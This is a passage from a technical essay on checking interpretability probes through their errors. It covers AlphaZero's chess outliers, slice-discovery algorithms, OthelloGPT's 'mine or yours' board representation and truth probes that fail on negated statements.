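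The probe's sparsity could also have caused the errors. McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a network marks a capturable queen with an activation tied to the queen's square. A sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often capturable and miss capturable queens elsewhere. Here, a probe reading features that already account for the recapture would have to subtract a queen's value whenever White can take one, and the sparsity penalty may have kept it from learning to do this for a rare situation. A less sparse probe on the same split would test this. If its errors on the 12 positions were small, the activations would contain Stockfish's score in a less accessible form.

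Even if the look-ahead explanation is right, this is a slightly odd example of a network departing from a *human* concept, because a human player would also say that White is fine when about to recapture. The mismatch is with a labelling rule, on positions where Stockfish's designers do not rely on that rule, so it lies somewhere between a wrong label and a different concept. The example does show that researchers can use large residuals to find positions where two ways of scoring give different results, which is useful.

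### How strong is 12 out of 12?

White can take a queen in all 12 positions, but how strong this evidence is depends on how often the same is true in comparable positions that the probe gets right. If that share is p, and the positions are independent, the probability of finding a queen capture in all 12 by chance is p¹².

| Share of comparable positions where White can take the queen | Chance of 12 out of 12 |
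|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 4,096 |
| 80% | about 1 in 15 |
| 90% | about 1 in 3.5 |

Luck is a poor explanation if the opponent's queen can be captured in 10% or 50% of all positions, but if the share is 90%, the finding is close to worthless. McGrath and colleagues do not report the share, although they computed the concept "can capture the opponent's queen" for every position.

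The high rows of the table are plausible because the comparable positions are not a random sample of chess positions. All 12 outliers had negative scores, and errors this large probably require very negative scores. Strong players usually resign when they are a queen down. So if the player to move in a human game is a queen behind, there is a good chance they are about to recapture.

Positions with extreme labels also tend to have large residuals, whatever the network has learned. For an ordinary least-squares probe, the residual is uncorrelated with the prediction, and it follows that

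Cov(c, r) / Var(c) = 1 − R²

With an R² of 0.75, the residual therefore changes by an average of 0.25 for each unit of the label. A position whose score is four standard deviations below the mean has an expected residual as large as one standard deviation of the score. The residuals have half the standard deviation of the score (√0.25 = 0.5), so that position's expected residual is two residual standard deviations from zero. The sparsity penalty tends to pull predictions further towards the average, which strengthens the effect. A list of the largest errors will contain many positions with very low scores, and many of those may be unfinished queen exchanges, even if the network does not treat them differently from other positions.

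Hindsight is a smaller problem. McGrath and colleagues say that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint (a saved stage of training) they tried, and that they did not tune the cutoff. They therefore did not search through hundreds of probes for one with an attractive pattern. But they noticed the queens only after looking at the positions, and could equally have noticed pins, forks or checks. Their list had 116 custom concepts. If each held in half of comparable positions, the chance that at least one would fit all 12 outliers would be at most 116/4,096, or 2.8%.

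The calculation also treats the positions as independent. The 30,000 test positions come from 100,000 games, so few of the outliers are likely to share a game, but they could share an opening. Thousands of games pass through the same early queen trade, and removing exact duplicates still leaves boards that differ by a single pawn move. If the 12 positions contained only four distinct exchanges, the chance at a 50% base rate would be 1 in 16 instead of 1 in 4,096.

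### The clustering plot

In the 2021 paper, McGrath and colleagues infer that the outliers resemble each other in how the network represents them, and not merely in having low scores. They used t-SNE, a method that tends to place inputs with similar activations close together on a flat map. The outliers were surprisingly close to one another. Positions with extremely high or low Stockfish scores also formed clusters, but many of those clusters contained no outliers.

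This helps a little, because it suggests that some positions with extreme scores do not produce extreme errors, so a low score is not enough by itself. But the plot does not show what the clustered positions share. Boards in the middle of a queen trade are alike in many ways, such as the number of pieces left and the open lines between the queens, and a network could group them for any of those reasons. The journal version of the figure drops the plot.

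The researchers also did not intervene on the network, and they say plainly that probing measures a correlation. They describe intervention as difficult partly because chess concepts are entangled. For instance, if a queen is pinned to its king, nobody can move it out of danger without exposing the king to check. Changing the activations directly avoids that problem but may push the network into states it never normally enters. Without intervening, they could have compared the probe's scores with the network's own value v for the 12 positions. A value near zero would suggest that the network evaluates the position as if the recapture had already happened, and a value near −1 would be strong evidence against the look-ahead explanation.

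McGrath and colleagues think the case is "likely to be exceptional" and that prediction errors will often indicate a simple failure of the probe.

### Signs, comparison cases and smaller errors

Squaring makes large errors stand out but discards their direction. Direction was essential in the chess example because the pattern covers only the positions where the probe's score was too favorable to White. If errors in one direction are larger, they can also fill most of a squared list, as they did here, where only about three errors in the other direction appeared. It is better to keep the signed residual r(x) and make two lists, one of the 15 most positive values and one of the 15 most negative.

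Each list needs comparison cases. For every outlier, a researcher can pick about ten ordinary positions with small residuals that match it in Stockfish score, number of pieces left and presence of both queens, since any of these might cause a large error by itself. The share of these positions in which White can take the queen is the p in the calculation above. Sometimes the match is impossible. If nearly every position with a score around −9 is an unfinished queen exchange, there may be few ordinary ones to compare with, and the researcher cannot tell from the data whether the large errors come from the low score or from the queen being about to be captured. This would be worth checking before claiming that the network's concept differs from ours.

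In chess a program can check whether a capture is legal, but in most domains a person has to judge what the outliers have in common. That person should see the outliers and the comparison cases mixed together, without knowing which are which. Otherwise they can easily find something that all the outliers share and miss that the comparison cases share it too.

It also helps to check what share of all the positions with a given feature are outliers. Suppose White could take a queen in 3,000 of the test positions, or 10%. The 12 outliers would be only 0.4% of that group, so "White can take the queen" would be a poor description of where the probe fails badly. A narrower description, such as "White is a queen down and can recapture", might fit far fewer positions but have a much higher rate of large errors among them.

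The moderate errors matter because the cutoff may have shaped the finding. Queens are the most valuable pieces that can be captured, so unfinished queen exchanges produce the largest gaps between the pieces on the board and the likely result. Unfinished exchanges of rooks, worth five pawns each, or knights, worth three, should produce smaller errors in the same direction. A cutoff at the 99.95th percentile would exclude nearly all of them. The top 1% would contain 300 positions and the top 5% would contain 1,500, enough to look for rook and knight exchanges, though a program would have to do the first sorting. If the smaller errors followed the values of the pieces, that would be evidence for the look-ahead explanation. If they didn't, the pattern would be specific to queens or to the probe.

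### Later chess studies

Other researchers could not rerun the analysis on AlphaZero itself, because DeepMind has not released its weights. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, rebuilt the probing method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained in the same way, and got similar accuracy. One of their nine concepts was whether the opponent's queen can be captured. Anyone could therefore use a comparable network to measure the base rate missing from the AlphaZero analysis.

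Most later work on chess networks has studied other questions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reviews several studies that looked for a representation of the board, for look-ahead and for the roles of particular attention heads, which move information between squares. By its account, none examined a probe's residuals. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied AlphaZero in the board game Hex and paired its probes with tests of the agent's behaviour, which the chess analysis of outliers lacked. Other papers, including *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, study how far chess networks' concepts differ from human ones.

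*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) comes closest to a matched comparison, although it studies the network's choice of moves and not a probe's readings. The researchers applied a version of the logit lens to Leela on 10,000 chess puzzles, each with one clearly winning line. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right solution but the final output did not. A sacrifice featured in 57% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 26% of the puzzles that Leela solved. The 57% would mean little without that comparison. The two groups were not matched for difficulty, however, so part of the gap could arise because puzzles with sacrifices are harder.

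Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. To test this, they shifted the activations at one late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, as measured by Stockfish 8's threat score. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, while random shifts of the same kind helped much less. On a separate set made up only of forgotten puzzles, the change recovered 71.7%. On the original 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

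## Sorting errors into groups and naming them

A person can look at twelve chess positions and notice that each one has a queen to capture. With 1,500 errors this is much harder, and a pattern that covers only a tenth of them is easy to miss. Slice discovery algorithms automate the sorting by looking for groups of inputs that have a high error rate and enough in common for a person to describe.

Researchers wrote most of these algorithms for image classifiers, where the errors are the model's own wrong answers. To use one on a probe, a researcher replaces the model's answer with the probe's prediction and the correct answer with the human label, both for held-out inputs. Little else has to change, but each slice of errors then shows only where the probe and the label disagree, not necessarily where the model answers wrongly.

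### Clustering with the errors included

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, and similar inputs usually have similar lists. It can come from a network's own activations or from a separate network, called an encoder. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) searched a model's final hidden layer for regions where the model performs poorly.

Ordinary clustering would group photographs by what they show, whether or not the probe read them correctly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built the errors into the clustering. Their algorithm starts with an embedding e, a label y and a prediction ŷ for each input. For photographs, the embeddings come from CLIP, a pair of encoders that give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. Domino assumes that every input belongs to one of several slices, and that each slice has a typical embedding with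 some spread around it, a mix of labels and a mix of predictions. It adjusts these quantities to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(eᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here i indexes the inputs, j indexes the slices, and P(j) is the share of inputs in slice j. The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embeddings. If γ is zero, the errors have no effect on the slices. If γ is large, missed dogs and correctly detected dogs tend to end up in different slices even when their photographs look alike.

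To name a slice, Domino averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. For a slice of missed dogs in snow, it would subtract the average dog embedding, ideally leaving something close to "snow". It then compares the result with CLIP's embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the best match.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they had created the weak spots, or slices, themselves. They did this by making a subclass rare in the training data, correlating the class with another property, or mislabelling some examples. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the first name it suggested was right for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the type of slice. Since Domino missed most of the slices, its failure to find any in a probe's errors is weak evidence that the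 errors have no pattern.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, work with the size of each error, which suits numerical concepts such as "number of dogs". Their algorithm links every input to its nearest neighbours in the embedding, setting qᵢⱼ to 1 if j is one of i's neighbours and to 0 otherwise. It then gives each input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 to maximise

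Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ, with Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

The first term favours inputs with a large loss lᵢ, which for a probe could be the squared residual. The second term favours inputs that are neighbours of each other, and λ balances the two. The limit keeps the slice to a fraction α of the n inputs. To find another slice, the researcher removes the first slice and runs the algorithm again. To separate readings that are too low from those that are too high, the researcher can run the algorithm once for each, setting the other errors to zero.

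Yu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 886 test cases of the same kind. They took the ten inputs that an algorithm placed most confidently in a slice and counted how many belonged to the known slice, a measure called precision at 10.

| Cause of the weak spot | Domino | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated property | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare subclass | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels | 51.7% | 60.6% |

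They also examined a classifier for blond hair, which classified 76.4% of blond people correctly. Its accuracy was 33.8% on the slice that their algorithm found, and every face in a random sample from that slice was a man's. Its accuracy on Domino's slice was almost the same, 34.6%, but that slice included more women, so the pattern was harder to see.

### Tagging the inputs first

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) chooses descriptive tags before searching for groups of errors, whereas clustering finds a group first and then needs a name for it. A GPT model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as pose, clutter and sharpness, along with possible tags for each attribute. It then gives every image one tag per attribute. Finally, the algorithm searches for combinations of tags on which the classifier does badly.

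Twenty attributes with four tags each give 80 single tags, 3,040 pairs and 72,960 triples. HiBug2 starts with single tags and builds larger combinations from them. Adding a tag can never increase the number of matching images, so once a combination matches fewer than ten, the algorithm drops it and every larger combination that contains it. It can't rule out combinations by accuracy in this way, because adding a tag can raise or lower accuracy. For combinations of four tags, the search was about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

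Finally, HiBug2 removes any combination on which the classifier does better than on a simpler version of that combination. The remaining combinations count as error slices if the classifier's accuracy on them is more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested three classifiers on photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, and found 1,086, 499 and 384 error slices. One of the classifiers tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

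A thousand slices can come from fewer than a thousand separate faults. Chen and colleagues trained the first classifier further on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears, which raised its accuracy on that slice from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of the tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on slices that shared neither.

Because tags depend only on the inputs, a researcher can tag a dataset once and reuse the tags for every probe and layer. But the search can only find slices that the tags describe. If no tag covers the weather, the snow photographs will at best be grouped under "white background".

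### Slices built from human-named concepts

Tags come from a separate model and may be unrelated to how the network reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of human-named concepts, such as a bird's size and wing colour, and then compute the answer from those predictions alone.

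CB-SLICE takes only the inputs that the model got wrong. For each concept, it calculates how far the answer would move if someone set that concept to absent or present:

T = (1 − p) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + p · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

The model gives the concept a probability p, and the model's answer ŷ is a probability for each class. Setting the concept to absent gives ŷ₀, setting it to present gives ŷ₁, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest average T and clusters the errors by the model's confidence in each of those concepts. To name a cluster, it changes the concepts again, one at a time, and picks those that most affect whether an input belongs to the cluster.

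Konforti and colleagues compared algorithms on four datasets with known weak spots. These are the precision-at-10 scores for models that learned the concepts and the answers together:

| Dataset | Spotlight | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Faces | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Pairs of digits | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

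CB-SLICE's scores are somewhat inflated because the concept lists included the properties behind the weak spots, such as the background in the bird photographs. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs complete and accurate concept labels. Rankings also depend on who runs the comparison. Spotlight did very badly in this one but scored between 29% and 43% in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

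CB-SLICE can find sources of error beyond those already known. The known source of error in the bird data is the background, but the model still classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. CB-SLICE traced one group of mistakes to the concept "medium size". About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, and the model had wrongly judged some land birds to be medium-sized.

Most networks have no concept bottleneck, but a researcher could train extra probes for "snow", "grass", "indoors" and so on, using the same activations, and cluster the dog probe's errors by the extra probes' readings. The group names would then be weaker evidence of what causes the errors than names from a bottleneck model. A bottleneck model's answer depends only on the listed concepts, so changing one shows how much it affects the answer. In an ordinary network, a high "snow" reading may correlate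 with the errors without contributing to them.

### The model's activations or an outside encoder

The choice of embedding limits which slices a clustering algorithm can find. If a network does not distinguish snow from sand, its activations will mix dogs in snow with dogs on beaches, and no clustering of those activations will separate them. Clustering the embeddings from an outside encoder such as CLIP probably will.

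On photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that precision at 10 was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP or another outside encoder than with the classifier's own activations. The gap was much smaller when a correlated property had caused the weak spot. They reason that a model relying on such a property probably carries it in its activations.

That exception matters for finding misgeneralised concepts, which often depend on such a property. The model's activations should also contain any confounder the probe relies on, because they are the probe's only input.

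Outside encoders miss other slices. CLIP learned from photographs and their captions, so it may scatter inputs that the network groups by a feature captions rarely mention, such as the texture of fur. There may be no suitable outside encoder for chess positions or an agent's internal states.

The model's own activations have one further drawback for probe errors. A linear probe divides them with a flat boundary, and every missed dog lies on the "not dog" side. Missed dogs therefore have something in common by construction, and a cluster of them may reflect only that. One remedy is to remove the direction that the probe reads before clustering:

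z′ = z − [(w · z) / (w · w)] w

If the missed dogs still cluster, they share something besides a low "dog" reading. Running the algorithm on both embeddings takes little compute, and a slice that appears in only one of them is still worth checking.

### When the name covers more than the slice

Suppose a test set contains 400 photographs of dogs on sofas, and the dog probe is wrong on 20 of them, the same 5% error rate as everywhere else. An algorithm that looks for high error rates could still group those 20 errors with 10 similar photographs that the probe got right. This slice has an error rate of 67%, as high as the one in the snow. Anyone who looks through it will name it "dogs on sofas", which correctly describes all 30 photographs, even though the probe is no worse on dogs on sofas than on anything else.

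Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people are misled in this way. They trained a network to detect everyday objects and chose five of them, including giraffes and skis. For each object, they produced four slices with Domino, four with PlaneSpot, a similar algorithm, and four by randomly picking images in which the network had missed the object. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 of the 60 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, the students saw 20 images and described a group on which they thought the network did badly.

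This gave 180 descriptions, three for every slice. The researchers searched for photographs that fitted each description, confirmed up to 40 by eye and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the network's accuracy on that object in general. They could not find 15 matching photographs for 44 of the descriptions, which left 136.

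| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fit their slice well were no more likely to be correct. Among slices from the two algorithms, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images. People also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of these slices, and they gave three different ones for 30%.

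Verdicts on descriptions near the 20-point threshold are uncertain, because with 15 photographs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. The three methods still ranked in the same order at every threshold the researchers tried.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms cause the problem by favouring high error rates, which leads them to select a group's failures and leave out its successes. An algorithm that sorts a probe's errors has the same bias towards high error rates.

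### Testing the description

The remedy is to treat the description as a hypothesis and test it. The researcher sets the slice aside, gathers every input that fits the description, including those the probe gets right, and measures the error rate again. If the description is "dogs on sofas", this means finding all 400 photographs that fit it.

Whoever gathers the examples should not see the labels or the probe's predictions. Keyword searches are often too crude. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that searching one set of hotel reviews for the word "location" picked up only 6% of the texts about location. A longer list of phrases, which they wrote after reading 30% of the examples, still picked up only 65%.

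Their tool, SemSlicer, uses language models instead, which they call semantic slicing. It turns a description into a yes/no question and has a stronger model answer it for eight examples. A cheaper model then uses those answered examples to answer the question for the whole dataset. For 6,000 online comments, this cost about $1.70 per description, compared with an estimated $432 for paid workers.

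Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups in four text datasets where membership was already known. The classifier did significantly worse on 7 of the groups than on the dataset as a whole. Using SemSlicer's versions of the groups, the researchers identified all 7, plus one false alarm, where accuracy was 63.8% on the texts SemSlicer had gathered and 70.6% on the correct group. Gathering mistakes can therefore make a classifier seem to do significantly worse on a group when it doesn't, so checking a sample by hand is worthwhile. But the known memberships are imperfect too. When the researchers reread 40 comments that SemSlicer seemed to have included wrongly, they thought 24 did belong.

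Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, point out that a high error rate in a group can also come from sloppy grouping. They have a model score how well each input fits the group's description, from 0 to 1, and check whether errors become more common as the score rises. If snow is the problem, for example, errors should be more common for dogs in a blizzard than for dogs beside a patch of slush. Their main test takes the steepest rise in any stretch of the scores, and searching several stretches makes it more likely to find a steep rise by chance. They also provide a rank correlation with a significance test, which seems safer for a small dataset.

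A researcher who already has a hunch can also skip slice discovery. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) built VISLIX, a tool that lets experts describe a group in their own words and see how a detector performs on it.

### Two hundred candidate slices

Testing many descriptions produces false alarms. A test at the 5% level flags, on average, one in twenty slices where nothing is wrong. With 200 candidates and no real pattern in the errors, a researcher should expect about ten "significant" slices, each with a name and probably a plausible story. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000.

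Small slices are the most likely to have low accuracy by chance. HiBug2 found 1,086 slices for a classifier whose overall accuracy, in a separate test, was 78%. If its accuracy were 78% on every kind of image, a slice of ten images would still fall more than 20 percentage points short about 5% of the time. For a slice of fifty, the chance is about 0.04%. Some of the 1,086 slices are therefore probably noise, but not all of them. When Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on extra images that matched its worst slices, accuracy on new data rose to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% when they used the same number of random images.

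If the candidates are fixed in advance, as with a list of tags, the researcher can use a stricter threshold. For 200 candidates, a threshold of 0.025% (5% divided by 200) keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. This does not work for clusters that an algorithm built using the errors. Those clusters have high error rates on that data by design, so testing them on the same data can't show whether the pattern is real.

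Splitting the data solves both problems. The researcher finds and names slices on one half, writes the descriptions down, gathers the matching inputs in the other half and tests only the slices that passed the first time. Suppose 10 of the 200 candidates are real and each test detects a real slice 80% of the time. The expected numbers are:

| | Real slices | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10 | 190 |
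| Significant in the first half | 8 | 9.5 |
| Significant in both halves | 6.4 | 0.5 |

More than half of the findings are false after the first half, and about 7% are false after the second. Clusters will produce more false alarms in the first half, but the test on the second half is still valid because the errors in that half did not influence the slices.

Labels and predictions must not influence which inputs belong to a slice in the second half of the data. Domino's model uses both to assign inputs to slices. If a researcher applies it unchanged to the second half, it can group the new errors as it did the old ones and appear to confirm any slice. Assigning inputs by the slice's written description avoids this.

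Splitting the data leaves fewer inputs for testing each slice. Suppose the probe is wrong on 5% of inputs overall and on 20% of those in a real slice. With 50 matching inputs in the second half, a test at the 5% level would confirm the slice about 95% of the time. With 10, it would do so only about a third of the time. The snow photographs are an easy case because a half with 30 of them should contain about 20 errors, compared with one or two at a 5% error rate. If a slice is rarer or its error rate is closer to the overall rate, the researcher may have to collect new inputs that fit the description before drawing any conclusion.

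## Revising the concept until the pattern in the errors disappears

Suppose a slice of errors also appears in the second half of the data. The researcher knows where the probe and the labels disagree, but not what the network computes there instead. One way to find out is to guess a different concept that would have produced those errors, relabel the data with it, train the same kind of probe again, and check whether the errors still have a pattern. If they do, the researcher needs to change the guess.

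Researchers have worked through this in most detail for OthelloGPT, a network trained on Othello move records, and for the word "not". The same short piece of algebra explains both cases, though they look unrelated.

### The colour of a disc in OthelloGPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and every trapped disc turns over. A disc can therefore change colour many times during a game.

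*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) describes OthelloGPT, a network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network receives only the list of squares played so far, without the board or the rules, and learns to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction is illegal only 0.01% of the time.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, only 5 to 7 percentage points better than the same probes on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7%. They reasonably concluded that if the network represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form.

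Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, reached a different conclusion after looking at single neurons, some of which were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. One would expect this from a network that tracks whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour, because that player changes every turn.

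In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player to move.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

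Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found nearly the same gap. Probe accuracy reached at most 75.8% for colour and 99.5% for "mine" and "yours". The new labels also worked on a single-layer network.

### Why a linear probe cannot read the colour

Write c = +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Then

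c = m · t

| To move (t) | Owner of the disc (m) | Colour (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Player to move (+1) | Black (+1) |
| Black (+1) | Opponent (−1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Player to move (+1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Opponent (−1) | Black (+1) |

Suppose the activations carry m and t, each along its own direction, but not their product. A linear probe can then only form a score such as

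s = αm + βt + δ

and choose the weights α, β and δ. To get the colours right, s has to be positive in the top and bottom rows of the table. Adding those two scores gives (α + β + δ) + (−α − β + δ) = 2δ, so δ must be positive. The score also has to be negative in the two middle rows, and adding those gives 2δ again, so δ must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. More training data would not help.

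If the researcher keeps only the positions where Black is to move, t is always +1 and colour equals ownership, so a linear probe can easily learn colour. But on White's turns c = −m, so the same probe assigns every disc the wrong colour. Nanda found that linear probes trained on one player's turns were almost perfect on those turns, and worked reasonably well on the other player's turns after he reversed their output.

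The formula also accounts for the 75% figure. In Garg's test positions, 46% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. Garg's linear colour probe scored 0.74.

This pattern is easy to miss in a list of errors. The colour probe does about equally badly on Black's turns and White's turns, on black discs and white ones, and on the mover's discs and the opponent's, so none of these groups stands out as an error slice. The pattern appears only when the researcher groups the signed residuals by both whose turn it is and who owns the disc. For discs that belong to the mover, every residual is positive when Black is to move and negative when White is. A search over combinations of tags could find this if the tags included ownership.

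Training a probe on one group and testing it on the other makes the pattern much more obvious, because the errors no longer look random. The probe is almost always right in the group it was trained on and almost always wrong in the other. This takes one extra training run per suspected property and is worth doing whenever a linear probe does badly everywhere and a nonlinear one does well.

### Did the new labels make the task easier?

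The jump from 75% to 99% would mean little if "mine" and "yours" were just easier to predict from the list of moves. Garg uses his floors to test this. His richest description of the input records who placed each disc and how long ago, but it ignores captures, so every disc keeps its original color.

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
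| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The floors are almost the same, so the new target is about as hard to predict from placement alone as the old one. The linear colour probe's 74% accuracy is below its floor and, on its own, gives no reason to think that the network tracks captures. With the new labels, a linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom.

About four of the 25 points of improvement come from the relabelling itself. When Garg restricted the floor to linear predictors, it was 0.76 for colour and 0.80 for ownership, because his description of the moves also records who placed a disc relative to the player to move.

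The floor depends on what the simple description includes. A description with only the move number and the square gives 0.62, and adding whether the square was among the last four moves raises this to 0.66. Even the linear colour probe appears to recover a third of the headroom when measured against the weakest of these floors.

The errors that remained after the labels were revised also have a pattern. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes become less accurate towards the end of the game. In the same positions, the network often determines its legal moves before the layer where the probes can decode the whole board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a network may not need the full board to find one. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the network stops computing the exact board because it has a shortcut, or learned the shortcut because it computes the board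 poorly. "Mine or yours" seems to describe the network's board well in the middle of the game and somewhat less well at the end.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small nonlinear probes on LLaMA-30b's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The training statements were about animals, cities, chemical elements and other topics, and nearly all were affirmative. The researchers then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

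| Test topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after adding negations to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers. In the last column, adding affirmative statements on the test topic and negated statements on the other topic helped less than one might expect.

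Levinstein and Herrmann suggest several concepts that a probe could have picked up instead of truth, including "true and contains no negation". The errors give some evidence about which one. A probe that picked up exactly that concept would call every negated statement false, so it would be right about half the time. But five of the six scores in the middle column are below 50%. The lowest score for companies, 43% on 550 statements, is about three standard errors below chance, so something was pushing the probes towards the wrong answer.

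| What the probe reads | Accuracy on affirmative statements | Accuracy on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | 100% | 100% |
| The statement is true and contains no negation | 100% | 50% |
| The statement would be true without the "not" | 100% | 0% |

The bottom row would push in that direction. The sentence "Paris is not in Australia" is true, but removing "not" makes it false. A probe that tracked the underlying claim and ignored the "not" would get every negated statement wrong. Most of the observed scores lie between the bottom two rows, so these probes may have read a mixture of the two.

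The algebra is the same as in Othello. Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, which linguists call its polarity, and let k be +1 if the statement would be true without the "not" and −1 otherwise. Then

y = k · p

Truth corresponds to colour, the underlying claim corresponds to ownership, and polarity corresponds to whose turn it is.

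### When the reversal happens

Unlike the Othello model, a language model may represent both y and k. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that truth occupies two directions in the activations. The general direction separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they are negated, while the polarity-dependent direction reverses the separation for negated statements.

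Let u be the general direction and h the polarity-dependent one, and suppose that the two are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. Each vector's length shows how strongly the network carries that signal. The activations for a statement are then

z = y·u + k·h + everything else

For affirmative statements k = y, so the truth-related part is y(u + h). For negated statements k = −y, so it is y(u − h). A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements uses the direction u + h. Its score on an affirmative statement, leaving out everything else, is

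y (u + h) · (u + h) = y (|u|² + |h|²)

and its score on a negated one is

y (u + h) · (u − h) = y (|u|² − |h|²)

The affirmative score always has the right sign, but the negated score does only if |u| is larger than |h|. If the two are equal, the probe is at chance on negated statements, and if the polarity-dependent part is larger, its answers to them are reversed. The two cross terms in the second equation cancel, so for this kind of probe the condition holds even when the directions are not orthogonal.

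OthelloGPT is the extreme case in which colour has no general direction of its own. With |u| = 0, the reversal is complete.

The algebra also shows how to find a better direction. The truth direction is u + h for affirmative statements and u − h for negated ones, so a researcher with labelled examples of both kinds can recover u as half the sum of the two directions and h as half their difference.

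Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, did this for a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, writing each fact in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, negated and false. The facts used for testing did not appear in training. At layer 14 of 28:

| Direction | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| From affirmative statements only | Affirmative | 0.981 |
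| From affirmative statements only | Negated | 0.079 |
| General direction u | Negated | 0.954 |

The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. Under the orthogonal model, this cosine equals (|u|² − |h|²) / (|u|² + |h|²), so |h|² is about 2.4 times |u|². This is consistent with the reversal, which requires the polarity-dependent part, h, to be larger than u.

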